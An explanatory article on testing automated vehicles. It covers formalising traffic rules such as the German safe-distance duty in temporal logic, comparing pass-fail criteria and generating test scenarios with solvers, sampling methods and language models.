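German traffic regulations, known as the StVO, require a driver to stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, as *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on decision-making for automated vehicles, summarises the duty. No program can check "far enough" without a number. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned this duty and other German motorway rules into formulas in four steps:

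1. They collected the relevant passages from the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and a legal commentary.
2. They rewrote each rule in precise everyday language, including the situations in which it applies, so that lawyers could check it.
3. They defined predicates, which are statements about a traffic situation that are either true or false, such as "the two cars are in the same lane".
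4. They joined the predicates with logical and temporal operators.

For the safe distance, the result looks like this, with the operators written out as words:

```
always (
    in_same_lane(ego, other) and in_front_of(ego, other)
    and not once[0 s, 3 s] ( cut_in(other, ego)
                             and previously not cut_in(other, ego) )
    implies keeps_safe_distance(ego, other)
)
```

`always` means the statement in brackets must be true at every time step. `once[0 s, 3 s]` is true if its condition held at some moment in the last three seconds. `previously` refers to the time step before, so the two `cut_in` lines together identify the moment a cut-in begins. By the paper's definition, a cut-in begins when the other car first occupies part of the ego's lane while heading towards it. The monitor repeats the check for every vehicle within sensor range.

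The three-second window limits the choice of logic. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) consider linear temporal logic, the simplest common option, unsuitable for rules with durations. Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic, which, like signal temporal logic, attaches time intervals to its operators.

`keeps_safe_distance` compares the gap between the bumpers with a required distance, which depends on both speeds (v), both cars' strongest braking (b) and the ego's reaction time (t):

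d = v²(ego) / 2b(ego) − v²(other) / 2b(other) + v(ego) · t

The first two terms are the braking distances of the two cars, and the third is the distance that the ego covers before it starts to brake. Suppose the ego drives at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) and the other car at 90 km/h (25 m/s), both can brake at 8 m/s², and the ego reacts in 0.5 seconds. Then

d = 69.4 − 39.1 + 16.7 = 47 m.

With the paper's values of 10 m/s² for the ego, 10.5 m/s² for the other car and 0.3 seconds, the same speeds require only 36 m. The rule of thumb for German drivers, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 60 m. Whether a gap of 40 m passes depends on the parameters, so a test report should state them next to the verdict.

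The formula also assumes that the car in front can brake at least as hard as the ego. If the car in front can brake at only 4 m/s² and both drive at 90 km/h, the formula returns −27 m, even though two cars driving bumper to bumper would touch as soon as the front one braked.

### The grace period after a cut-in

If the other car crosses the marking 25 m ahead of the ego at the speeds above, the gap is 22 m too short, but the driver who cut in caused the shortfall. Without an exception, the formula would fail the ego in every close cut-in, however well the ego responded. The `once` condition prevents this by switching off the distance requirement for three seconds after the cut-in begins. Maierhofer and colleagues list the three seconds among the parameters the user sets.

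The ego closes in at 8.3 m/s, so it would hit the other car after 3.0 seconds if neither changed speed. If the ego takes one second to respond, 16.7 m remain, and steady braking at 8.3² / (2 × 16.7) = 2.1 m/s² is just enough to avoid contact. Most drivers would call that firm but ordinary braking. A collision in this run should therefore count as a failure of the ego, even though the other driver created the danger.

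The safe-distance formula would not catch this failure. An ego that never brakes hits the other car at 3.0 seconds, just as the grace period ends, and the formula cannot be violated before then. A set of criteria therefore needs a separate rule about collisions.

Restoring the safe distance is much harder than avoiding contact. After the same one-second delay, the ego has two seconds left and must brake at about 4.6 m/s². With a grace period of five seconds, 2.7 m/s² would be enough.

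*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways at up to 130 km/h. After a cut-in, it requires the system to restore its following distance at the next opportunity, rather than within a fixed period, and without harsh braking, unless the system faces an emergency. An emergency is a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision. The worked cut-in is not an emergency, because the ego can avoid the crash by 2.8 m if it brakes at 2.5 m/s². Most people would find that response reasonable, and it arguably satisfies the regulation. But it breaks the formal rule, because three seconds after the crossing the ego is 5 m behind the other car at a speed that requires 25 m.

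### How narrowly a rule was kept

Robustness is a number that distinguishes a pass by 20 cm from a pass by 20 m, which a plain verdict does not. For a single comparison, it can be the margin, here the actual distance minus the required one. The value is positive if the ego kept the rule and negative if the ego broke it. The monitor combines margins by taking the smallest for "and" and the largest for "or". It takes the smallest value over time for "always" and the largest for "eventually", and it reverses the sign for "not".

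Suppose the ego follows another car and both drive at 120 km/h. The braking distances cancel out, so the required distance is 16.7 m. If the gap shrinks from 30 m to 18 m and then grows again, the robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is 1.3 m. After a software update, the gap falls to 16 m in the same test, and the robustness is −0.7 m. A team that tracks this number across versions can notice a decline before the car breaks the rule.

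Margins from different rules are hard to combine because they can have different units, and 1.3 m can't be compared with 5 km/h until someone chooses a common scale. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) points out that a simple margin also ignores how vehicles move. A car driving parallel to a lane marking 1 m away has the same margin as a car drifting towards it from that distance, although only the second is about to cross.

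Their alternative generates many paths that the ego could physically follow over a short period and combines them with the recorded or predicted movements of the other vehicles. It then counts how often the predicate keeps its current truth value and scales the result to a number between −1 and 1. Because this is slow, they trained a statistical model to estimate the number from the current situation alone. When they built the measure into a path planner, the planner obeyed the rules more robustly than the human drivers in their data. The simple margin still has an advantage in a test report, because an assessor can understand "1.3 m to spare" more easily than "robustness 0.4".

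### Legal rules, reference drivers and surrogate measures

Formal legal rules are one of three common kinds of criterion. They are appealing because society has already agreed on them, but ordinary drivers often break them. Maierhofer and colleagues applied their formulas to more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from drone recordings of German motorways. Although each recording lasted just a few seconds, only 63% of the vehicles always kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits, and 37% obeyed every rule checked. The formulas assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and a longer, more realistic one would have produced even more violations. An automated car that always keeps the formal safe distance leaves larger gaps than many people do, so other drivers may cut in more often.

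**Driver reference models** replace the legal question with a comparison. The software simulates a good human driver in the same situation, and if that driver would have avoided the crash, the automated system should have avoided it too. The United Nations regulation does this partly with a formula. The system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in and holds its speed if the time to collision exceeds

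closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The first term of the limit is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. The time to collision is measured when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking, and the sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. In the worked cut-in example, the limit is 1.04 seconds and the actual time to collision is about 3 seconds, so the system has to avoid the crash.

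In the logical cut-in scenario from the earlier sections, if the gaps are those at the moment timing starts, the formula makes a crash excusable in only five of the 120 combinations. These five have a gap of 10 m and a speed difference of 40 km/h, which give a time to collision of 0.9 seconds, below the limit of 1.28 seconds. The regulation also excuses a crash if the other car cuts in too close and then brakes as hard as it can. In the worked cut-in, the 22 m shortfall would make such a crash unavoidable.

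An annex to the regulation provides two simulated drivers as further guidance. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how they work. The first, the "competent and careful" driver, detects a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It has a reaction time of 1.15 seconds and brakes, at 7.6 m/s², only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. In the worked cut-in, it would start to brake one second after the crossing and match the other car's speed with almost 10 m to spare. The second driver uses fuzzy logic to treat danger as a matter of degree, and brakes gently at the first signs of a conflict.

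Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in the United States in which the human driver barely avoided a crash. They removed the human's braking from the recording and let each model take over. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a collision. The first model crashed in three, all with a fast lane change, because its reaction time stays the same however quickly the other car moves over. When it braked, it typically did so half a second later than the human. The second model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human, and in one case it braked for a car two lanes away.

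Selecting near-crashes favours the human drivers, who by definition avoided a collision, but the effect is probably small because only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. A reference driver that reacts too late lets an automated system pass the approval test despite a crash that an attentive person would have prevented. One that brakes at every small sideways movement may set a standard that no human could meet.

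*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) argues against judging systems by comparison with a reference driver. A regulator who writes a reference driver has in effect written driving software, which needs its own verification. If a system has to match the reference in every scenario, developers may also have to copy the reference driver's decisions.

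**Responsibility-Sensitive Safety** (RSS), which the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, falls between legal rules and driver models. It defines reasonable behaviour mathematically, and if all road users follow the definitions, no collision should occur. If one does occur, the party that broke them is responsible. Its safe-distance formula resembles the one above but is more pessimistic, because it allows for the possibility that the ego might accelerate during its reaction time and then brake only moderately. If the ego accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, the required distance in the cut-in example rises from 47 m to 52 m. If it then also brakes at only 4 m/s², the distance rises to 125 m, far more than drivers leave in normal traffic. Myers and Saigol add that good drivers reduce risks before anyone has behaved unreasonably. For instance, they avoid stopping just past a blind bend,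 even though other drivers have a duty not to hit them there.

**Surrogate measures** such as time to collision show how close a run came to a crash. They are easy to calculate and need no legal interpretation, but someone has to set the pass threshold. Whether 3 seconds is acceptable depends on who caused the situation. Time to collision also misses tailgating. If the ego follows 5 m behind another car and both drive at 120 km/h, the time to collision is infinite, although the safe-distance formula requires a gap of 16.7 m.

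| Criterion | Result for the worked cut-in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal safe-distance rule | The ego must restore the distance within 3 s, which takes braking at 4.6 m/s² | The verdict depends on chosen parameters |
| UN cut-in formula | The ego must avoid a collision (3.0 s against a limit of 1.04 s) | It applies only if the other car holds its speed |
| UN "competent and careful" driver | The model avoids the crash, so the ego should too | It reacts late to fast lane changes |
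| RSS | The other driver cut in too close, but the ego must still brake | It demands little anticipation |
| Time to collision | 3.0 s at the crossing | It has no built-in pass mark and misses tailgating |

Myers and Saigol suggest combining criteria according to how much a single run can prove. Breaking an absolute rule once fails the system, for example if the ego causes a collision when everyone else behaves reasonably. Other outcomes, such as a reduced safety margin or a crash that another driver provoked, receive a severity score, and these scores lead to a decision only when combined across many runs. In their test software, the simulator logs speeds and distances, and separate scripts evaluate the log afterwards. An engineer who changes the grace period from three to five seconds can therefore re-evaluate old runs without repeating them.

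### Vague words and national differences

Traffic law is vague partly on purpose. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that courts have to decide cases with little evidence, and precise limits would make this difficult. An automated car records its surroundings, so its compliance can be measured much more exactly. The person who writes the formula then has to make choices that the law left to judges. In the 2020 formulas, a car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are driving at 10 km/h or less. It impedes traffic if it drives 54 km/h or more below the speed it could reasonably choose. The ego would not be in congestion behind only two stationary cars, so it would have no duty to leave a path for an ambulance, though a judge might well decide that it did.

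Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) surveyed the field in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* and found no comprehensive set of formal traffic rules. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff have since extended coverage in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, which adds German rules for intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Most formulas still cover one type of road in one country.

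For approval, the United Nations regulation requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. Above 60 km/h, even the minimum following distance comes from national law. The same trace can pass in one country and fail in another. For example, an ego that passes a slower car on the right at 120 km/h breaks a German rule. The rule has an exception for queues, which the 2020 formulas apply when the traffic on the left moves at no more than 60 km/h and the ego is less than 20 km/h faster. On a multi-lane road in California, the same manoeuvre is usually legal.

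A team can use the same scenarios in every country and attach a different set of rules for each, provided that the predicates have the same meaning in every country. Some rules may come from the map file. Laws change on fixed dates, so the team also needs to record when each rule applied in order to interpret old test results.

### Rules that conflict

Suppose the other car cuts in 10 m ahead of the ego, driving 40 km/h slower, and a solid line separates the ego from a free lane on its left. If the ego stays in its lane and brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it hits the other car at 26 km/h. If it swerves, it avoids the crash but crosses the solid line. A monitor that treats all rules equally reports one violation in each case.

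One solution is to write exceptions into the rules, as with the grace period. The UN regulation, for example, lets the system cross a lane marking to avoid a collision, make way for emergency vehicles or get round an obstacle, if its sensors can assess the danger in the next lane. Exceptions are precise, but their number grows with every pair of rules that can conflict.

Another solution is to rank the rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) cites a formal version of the overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, that settles conflicts this way. The best-known general method is the rulebook, proposed in 2019. Each rule in a rulebook has a score for how badly a path violates it, and software compares two paths by the most important rule on which their scores differ. If "no collision" ranks above "no crossing of solid lines", a path that swerves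 across a solid line to avoid a collision is preferred to one that stays in its lane and collides.

Under a strict ranking, any improvement on a higher rule, however small, outweighs any violation of a lower one. If margins rank higher than keeping the lane clear, a slightly larger margin to a kerb could justify blocking an entire lane. Someone also has to decide the order, and a developer who does so privately makes a choice that affects other road users.

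The harder problem for a tester is that a ranking is meant for comparing paths, but a trace contains only one. If the ego could have prevented the crash by braking alone, swerving across the line was an unnecessary violation. The monitor therefore has to calculate alternatives, such as braking as hard as possible in the same lane, before it can classify a violation as justified.

### Tests that search for violations

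Once the rules are formulas, software can look for situations in which a driving system breaks them. LawBreaker, a tool that Sun, Poskitt and colleagues presented in 2022, did this for Chinese traffic law. Its users write each law in a language based on signal temporal logic. The tool runs scenarios, calculates how close each one came to breaking a law (a measure called robustness), and changes the closest ones to try to produce a violation. It also looks for different ways to break the same law. For the safe-distance rule, these would include gradually getting too close to the car ahead and failing to drop back after another car cuts in. In simulations with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the tool found 14 violations of the laws and 173 test cases that caused accidents.

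Many earlier tools counted a run as successful if the car reached its destination without a crash, so they would have missed a car that ran a red light on an empty road. A search guided by formal rules finds such cases, but only if someone has written the relevant rule correctly.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Chinese competition that applied the idea on real roads. Research institutions entered 20 automated driving systems, and a computer added virtual traffic to what the cars perceived. The organisers designed 15 urban scenarios to provoke violations, for example by combining lane markings with vehicles that set off at an awkward moment. An onboard monitor found that 85% of the systems crossed or straddled lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians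 at crossings. These results show that systems good enough to enter a national competition can share the same weakness. However, they come from research vehicles in deliberately difficult situations, so they are weak evidence of how often vehicles in commercial service break traffic rules.

### Translating law with language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and each change in the law means more work. Several groups have therefore tried using large language models to write them. In TR2MTL, an early attempt, a model proposed formulas in metric temporal logic and a person reviewed them. More recent studies have tried to remove the human review.

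Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked the model GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules about the solid white line, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. With 19 worked examples, it got 12 of the 20 right. When the researchers first restated the rules in simplified, more regular English, it got 11 right. It got 15 right with instructions to identify who does what under which conditions, describe the scene, and only then write the code. With so small a sample, 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate between about 50% and 90%.

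In one case the model mistakenly wrote "and" instead of "or" for a lane from which drivers may go straight ahead or turn left. It tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in way to express time. For vague terms, it invented predicates such as `safe_distance` without giving a distance. It captured many exceptions but did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

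Jian and colleagues worked with Chinese law and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They split five legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the traffic situations to which it applies. Given a new situation, the software retrieves the matching provisions, and the model extracts what the driver must and must not do. The team scored the results by their word overlap with a human-written answer, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.23 for duties and 0.15 for prohibitions without the legal texts, and 0.73 and 0.77 with the labelled provisions. An answer that omits the word "not" can overlap almost completely with the right one, so these scores don't show what share of the rules is correct. The output is ordinary text, which someone still has to turn into formulas.

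In a third study, *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) had GPT-4o mini read American crash reports and fill in a fixed form with the road, the vehicles and the section of the California Vehicle Code that someone had violated. The entries for the violated rule were 97% correct. A monitor with hand-written checks for 11 California rules then judged the simulated runs. This task is easier than open-ended translation because the model only has to recognise which rule applies, and people have already decided what the rule means.

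All three studies used small or older models, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Even a low error rate is a problem if nobody knows which rules are wrong. People soon notice a rule that is too strict, because good runs start to fail, but a rule that is too weak, or whose condition never becomes true, produces only passes. In the motorway recordings, every vehicle obeyed the rules on reversing and on emergency lanes, but only because the relevant situations never arose.

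Experts make such mistakes too. In the 2020 paper, the printed definition of unnecessary braking has "implies" where it needs "and", so read literally, it counts every car that is not braking as braking unnecessarily. The researchers' software evidently used a correct version, since 95% of the vehicles passed. A team can catch most errors of this kind by running each formula on a few traces that a lawyer has already judged, including at least one clear violation. It should also count how often each rule's condition was true during the tests, and treat a rule that never applied as untested.

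## Producing concrete tests from a description

If a rule about cut-ins never applied during a test campaign, the team has to produce more runs with cut-ins from its scenario description. Drawing values from the ranges is enough for the logical cut-in, but the abstract cut-in usually requires a constraint solver.

### RoadLogic, step by step

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes RoadLogic, an open-source tool that turns OpenSCENARIO DSL descriptions into simulated runs. It reads a subset of the language that covers motorways and conditions at the start and end of each phase. RoadLogic uses a solver to work out what the scenario's author left open, whereas the compiler by Gamage and Gamage runs scenarios without one.

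The tool first converts the description into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, with a condition on each arrow. A single `drive()` action becomes three states in a row, with the start condition on the first arrow and the end condition on the second. `serial` joins two diagrams end to end, `parallel` pairs every state of one with every state of the other, and `one_of` adds alternative routes. In the cut-in, one arrow would require the other car to be in the neighbouring lane, and a later arrow would require it to be in the ego's lane, 10–60 m ahead.

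A logic solver then looks for a rough plan that follows the arrows from start to finish. It treats the road as a grid of cells one metre long and one lane wide, and advances time in fixed steps of, for example, one second. In each step, every vehicle can change its speed and move sideways by at most one lane. Built-in rules forbid collisions, leaving the road, stopping after the start and changing lanes twice in a row. The solver starts with a short plan and adds steps until the plan meets all the conditions in order.

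Such a plan is too coarse to run as a test. If the other car is 11 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11 m between two one-second steps, so the plan can't place the lane crossing at a gap of exactly 10 m. RoadLogic therefore passes the planned positions to a motion planner, FrenetiX, as waypoints with deadlines. FrenetiX generates many short paths for each vehicle, discards those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and picks the best remaining one by criteria such as comfort. It repeats this during the run.

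Finally, a monitor compares the recorded trace with the automaton from the first step. RoadLogic also checks that all vehicles reached their waypoints in time. If either check fails, it rejects the run and makes a new plan.

Bartocci and colleagues tested the tool on seven descriptions: following a car, changing lanes, avoiding a parked vehicle, and four versions of overtaking. They first generated ten runs from each. All 70 runs conformed to their descriptions, and most took minutes to produce. But runs from the same description were very similar, because the solver tended to make each new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one.

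In a second experiment, they drew parameters such as the starting distances at random and had the solver make a separate plan for each draw. With 50 runs per description, the results varied far more. But some runs no longer conformed, and some attempts timed out, especially for a version of overtaking in which the slower car had to keep its lane. They measured similarity by the grid cells that the vehicles occupied during a run. This measure does not include speed, so two cut-ins on the same path count as identical even if the ego brakes gently in one and hard in the other.

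The perfect score in the first experiment doesn't carry over to tests of real driving software. FrenetiX drove all the vehicles toward waypoints that the solver had chosen to fit the description, whereas an ego vehicle under test makes its own driving decisions.

A run can also satisfy a description without being what its author wanted. The overtaking scenario required one car to start behind another, then be to its left, and finally be ahead of it in the same lane. In one accepted run, the car in front also moved into the left lane, so the two cars ended up in the required order without a normal overtaking manoeuvre. Adding a constraint that keeps the car being overtaken in its lane fixes this. The monitor checks only what the author wrote, so it could not have found the problem. Someone should therefore watch a sample of the accepted runs.

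### Getting different answers from a solver

RoadLogic's first ten runs were similar because of the way its solver searches, and other solvers have the same problem. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to get variety. Its toolchain translates a visual scenario notation into logical and arithmetic conditions, and a solver chooses the points that define each vehicle's path.

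A common way to get more solutions from a solver is to add a condition that excludes every earlier one, but the next solution may differ only slightly. In a scenario with a cyclist crossing from behind parked cars, this method produced large clusters of similar runs, and the second large cluster appeared only after nearly 200 solutions. Restarting the solver with a new random seed for each run gave the most varied collection.

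The variety took a lot of computing time. For a left turn across oncoming traffic, the searches with new seeds took more than four days in total, compared with about seven hours for the best exclusion method. However, searches with different seeds are independent, so they would take about an hour and a half if they spread evenly over 64 processor cores.

An earlier version of the toolchain had a bug that almost cancelled the effect of the seeds, so the method returned mostly duplicates and ranked last in the previous comparison. After Putze and colleagues fixed the bug, the method ranked first. A team should therefore check its generated runs for duplicates before counting them. It should also be careful when a solver reports that no solution exists. In a scenario where two cars overtake each other, the solver found no solution within eight seconds of scenario time, or within 24 seconds when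 each step lasted three seconds. The description was consistent, but the settings were too restrictive for the manoeuvre.

### Choosing values by sampling and search

The variety in a solver's output does not show how often a situation occurs in traffic, so teams often choose the parameter values by another method and leave only the remaining details to the solver.

Random sampling, the simplest method, draws test cases from a distribution the team chooses. If that distribution comes from good traffic data, the team can use the results to estimate how often a system fails. However, most runs are easy cases. For example, if a program draws the gap evenly from 10–60 m and the speed difference evenly from 10–40 km/h, only 9% of runs have a time to collision below two seconds at the crossing, and about one in 675 has less than one second. A batch of 1,000 runs has a 23% chance of containing none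 of these most dangerous cases, which would probably be even rarer with realistic frequencies.

Combinatorial selection spreads a small number of tests over many combinations. A cut-in with five attributes and four values for each has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Sixteen tests are enough to include every pair of values from different attributes, as in this table. Each cell is one test and gives the light and weather, the vehicle that cuts in, and the ego's speed in km/h.

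| Gap | 10 km/h slower | 20 km/h slower | 30 km/h slower | 40 km/h slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | dry day, car, 90 | dry night, van, 100 | wet day, lorry, 115 | wet night, motorcycle, 130 |
| 25 m | dry night, lorry, 130 | dry day, motorcycle, 115 | wet night, car, 100 | wet day, van, 90 |
| 40 m | wet day, motorcycle, 100 | wet night, lorry, 90 | dry day, van, 130 | dry night, car, 115 |
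| 60 m | wet night, van, 115 | wet day, car, 130 | dry night, motorcycle, 90 | dry day, lorry, 100 |

Five attributes form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160 combinations. Every test contains ten of them, so 16 tests cover all 160 exactly once. One test is unrealistic, because the lorry in the 25 m row would have to drive at 120 km/h, faster than speed limiters in the EU allow. Deleting that test would leave ten combinations untested, so an engineer has to rearrange the values or add tests. Software can do this, although *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that finding the smallest set of tests is NP-hard. For large problems, tools therefore produce a set that is small enough but not necessarily the smallest.

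The 16 tests contain only a quarter of all combinations of three values. They would miss a fault that appears only when a car cuts in at 10 m, 40 km/h slower, on a dry day, because the one test with that gap and speed difference uses a motorcycle on a wet night. Covering every combination of three values takes 64 tests. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. That figure is for software in general, and a camera's failure to see a white trailer may depend on more conditions. The method also tests nothing between the chosen values, such as a gap of 14 m, so the same paper combines the method with a search over continuous quantities.

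The research tool ComOpT works similarly. According to *ComOpT* (2021), it selects combinations, searches a map for places that fit them, and varies the resulting scenarios by adding road users. In tests of the driving software Apollo, it found cases in which the car hit crossing pedestrians or couldn't complete simple right turns.

Importance sampling is meant for estimating the rate of rare failures. The tester deliberately draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Each run receives a weight, which is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. Suppose gaps below 15 m make up 0.1% of real cut-ins, but the tester uses them in half of 1,000 runs. Runs with such a gap have a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the others have a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. If the ego collides in 50 of the close cut-ins and in none of the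 others, the estimated collision rate is

50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 cut-ins.

Ordinary random sampling would produce about one collision in 10,000 runs. But a single collision among the other 500 runs would raise the estimate to 21 times its value, because each of those runs has a large weight. The method works well only if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are. The tester also needs to know how often each situation occurs in real traffic. If close cut-ins are three times as common as assumed, the true collision rate is about three times the estimate. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) lists one study that used importance sampling to estimate how often the driver assistance software OpenPilot got into critical situations.

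Many of the other tools in the survey search for failures much as LawBreaker does, but they usually score each run by how close it came to a crash rather than to breaking a rule. This kind of search finds faults faster than random sampling when danger increases gradually before a failure, but the scores give little guidance when the failure is abrupt, for example because the camera suddenly loses an object.

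Search also tends to find useless failures. If the score is just the distance between the cars, the program will soon settle on cut-ins that make a crash unavoidable. The score should therefore exclude crashes that a competent driver could not have avoided. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a search tool that filters out invalid scenarios before running them. It requires vehicles to start on the road, a safe distance apart, and to be able to reach their goals legally.

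The methods can produce the same number of collisions with very different meanings:

| Method | Main use | Meaning of three collisions in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Solver with new seeds | Exploring what a description permits | The description allows at least three runs that end in a crash |
| Random sampling from traffic data | Estimating a failure rate | A rate of about 0.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.9% |
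| Combinatorial selection | Broad checks after a software change | Three combinations to investigate |
| Importance sampling | Estimating the rate of rare failures | No rate until each run has its weight |
| Search | Finding faults to repair | At least one fault, possibly the same one three times |

### Did the cut-in happen?

However the values are chosen, the ego can change the test by slowing down early. If it drives 10 km/h slower for the last five seconds of the approach in the concrete cut-in, the gap at the crossing is 44 m instead of 30 m, and the time to collision is 10.5 seconds instead of 4.3. A report that lists only the requested values would make it look as if the ego had passed a much harder test than it did.

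*Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports a larger discrepancy. The test recreated a recorded cut-in where the two vehicles were 7 m apart when the lane change began. In the simulation, Apollo drove the ego vehicle and slowed down when it detected the other vehicle, so the distance at that point was about 36 m. Slowing down may well have been good driving, but the run doesn't show how Apollo handles a cut-in at 7 m.

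Sometimes the planned manoeuvre fails altogether in simulation. In *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), a program generated all 144 intended scenarios without violating a constraint. When the scenarios ran in the CARLA simulator, some of the other cars could not reach their assigned places because the ego vehicle drove too fast or too slowly. Some crashed into each other while changing lanes because CARLA's vehicles moved differently from those in the program's model. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) argues that the descriptions its own method produces are correct by construction, but the ego vehicle can still leave the path the generator gave it.

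A monitor can detect such runs by checking each trace against the abstract scenario. A logical scenario is less suitable for this because, as Neurohr and colleagues explain, the monitor would have to work out which parameter values and driver models could have produced the trace. The test report should give the realised gap and speeds next to the requested ones, and coverage counts should use the realised values.

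One remedy is to let the other vehicles adapt during the test. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that predicts at every step whether the planned conflict with the ego can still happen. If it can't, the controller changes a car's speed or route, or assigns the manoeuvre to another car. In one cut-in scenario, the ego's speed made the manoeuvre impossible for the first car, so a second car cut in instead.

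To measure success, they divided the cut-in into three scenes: the other car starts in the neighbouring lane, moves into the ego's lane close ahead of it, and completes the manoeuvre and drives on. They set up each method with one simulated driver, then tested it with a more assertive driver and a more cautious one. The adaptive controller reached all three scenes on its first attempt. OSC2Runner, a later tool by Gamage and Gamage that follows a fixed script, reached one scene after 30 attempts. Traffic directed by a language model reached two, and a learned traffic model reached one.

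The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive controller. The second scene counts only if the cars come within 1 m of each other, so a cut-in at 30 m would fail, and a fixed script is unlikely to meet this condition. The two test drivers were also simple traffic models. Still, the results show that a script prepared for one ego may not work for another, which is a problem when comparing two versions of the same software.

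Adaptive traffic complicates that comparison in a different way. With a fixed script, the other car behaves the same way for both versions, but the resulting conflicts may differ. An adaptive controller creates the same kind of conflict for both versions by changing how the other car behaves. A cautious ego loses the benefit of its caution, because the other car keeps adjusting until the conflict occurs. The method is therefore useful for testing emergency responses but not for measuring how well a system avoids emergencies.

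Rong and colleagues could also make the conflict easier. In a left-turn scenario, they raised the controller's time-to-collision setting from zero to two seconds in half-second steps, and the driving software they tested succeeded more and more often. Such a series shows where a system starts to handle the conflict, which is more informative than a single crash that no driver could have prevented.

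### Drafting scenarios with language models

A team that starts from crash reports also has to write the scenarios, and large language models can do much of that work. Three success rates matter: the share of the source that the model interprets correctly, the share of the resulting files that run, and the share of runs that match the source.

*Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) turns crash reports into OpenSCENARIO XML files. Ji, Feng and colleagues collected 387 reports on automated vehicles in California, removed the rear-end collisions, and selected 33 distinct cases from the remaining 180. A DeepSeek model extracted the road users, their positions and their actions from each report. Other software matched each case to a stretch of road, and the model then filled in the missing parts of a prepared scenario file.

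The model identified the type of road user correctly in 97.6% of cases but was less accurate on the sequence of actions (90.2%) and positions (87.8%). All 33 files ran in CARLA, but only after people had corrected the errors, so the 100% run rate doesn't measure what the model can do alone. Of these files, 31 (93.9%) matched the reports, and in the other two the vehicles acted at the wrong time. Removing rear-end collisions also limits the collection, because when the ego vehicle hits a car that has just cut in, the collision is usually rear-end.

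Ji and colleagues then varied the weather, speeds, vehicles and obstacles to produce 4,373 files, all derived from the same 33 crashes. They ran 1,832 of them with the driving software Autoware and recorded 1,788 cases of unexpected behaviour. Only 179 were collisions, and 1,143 involved jerky or otherwise unsmooth driving.

In the pipeline by Safa and colleagues, the language model only fills in a form. The pipeline extends TARGET, an earlier tool that derives scenarios from traffic rules. The model checks its entries against the crash report, a sketch and the relevant rules. A template then turns the completed form into Scenic code, which prevents most syntax errors. Across 50 cases, the entries for weather, time and road were all correct, and those for vehicles were 97% correct.

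For each crash, the pipeline generated 2,000 variants, and two people rated samples of 20. In the two best groups of scenarios, more than 80% of the ratings were a full match. The pipeline is weakest when reports leave out information. If the speed is missing, it assumes 10 m/s (36 km/h), and if the other vehicle's direction is missing, it assumes that the vehicle was oncoming. An incomplete report of a motorway cut-in could therefore become a slow head-on encounter that runs without errors. Txt2Sce has similar defaults, including an initial speed of 6 m/s for a car. Reviewers need to see which values came from the report and which the software filled in.

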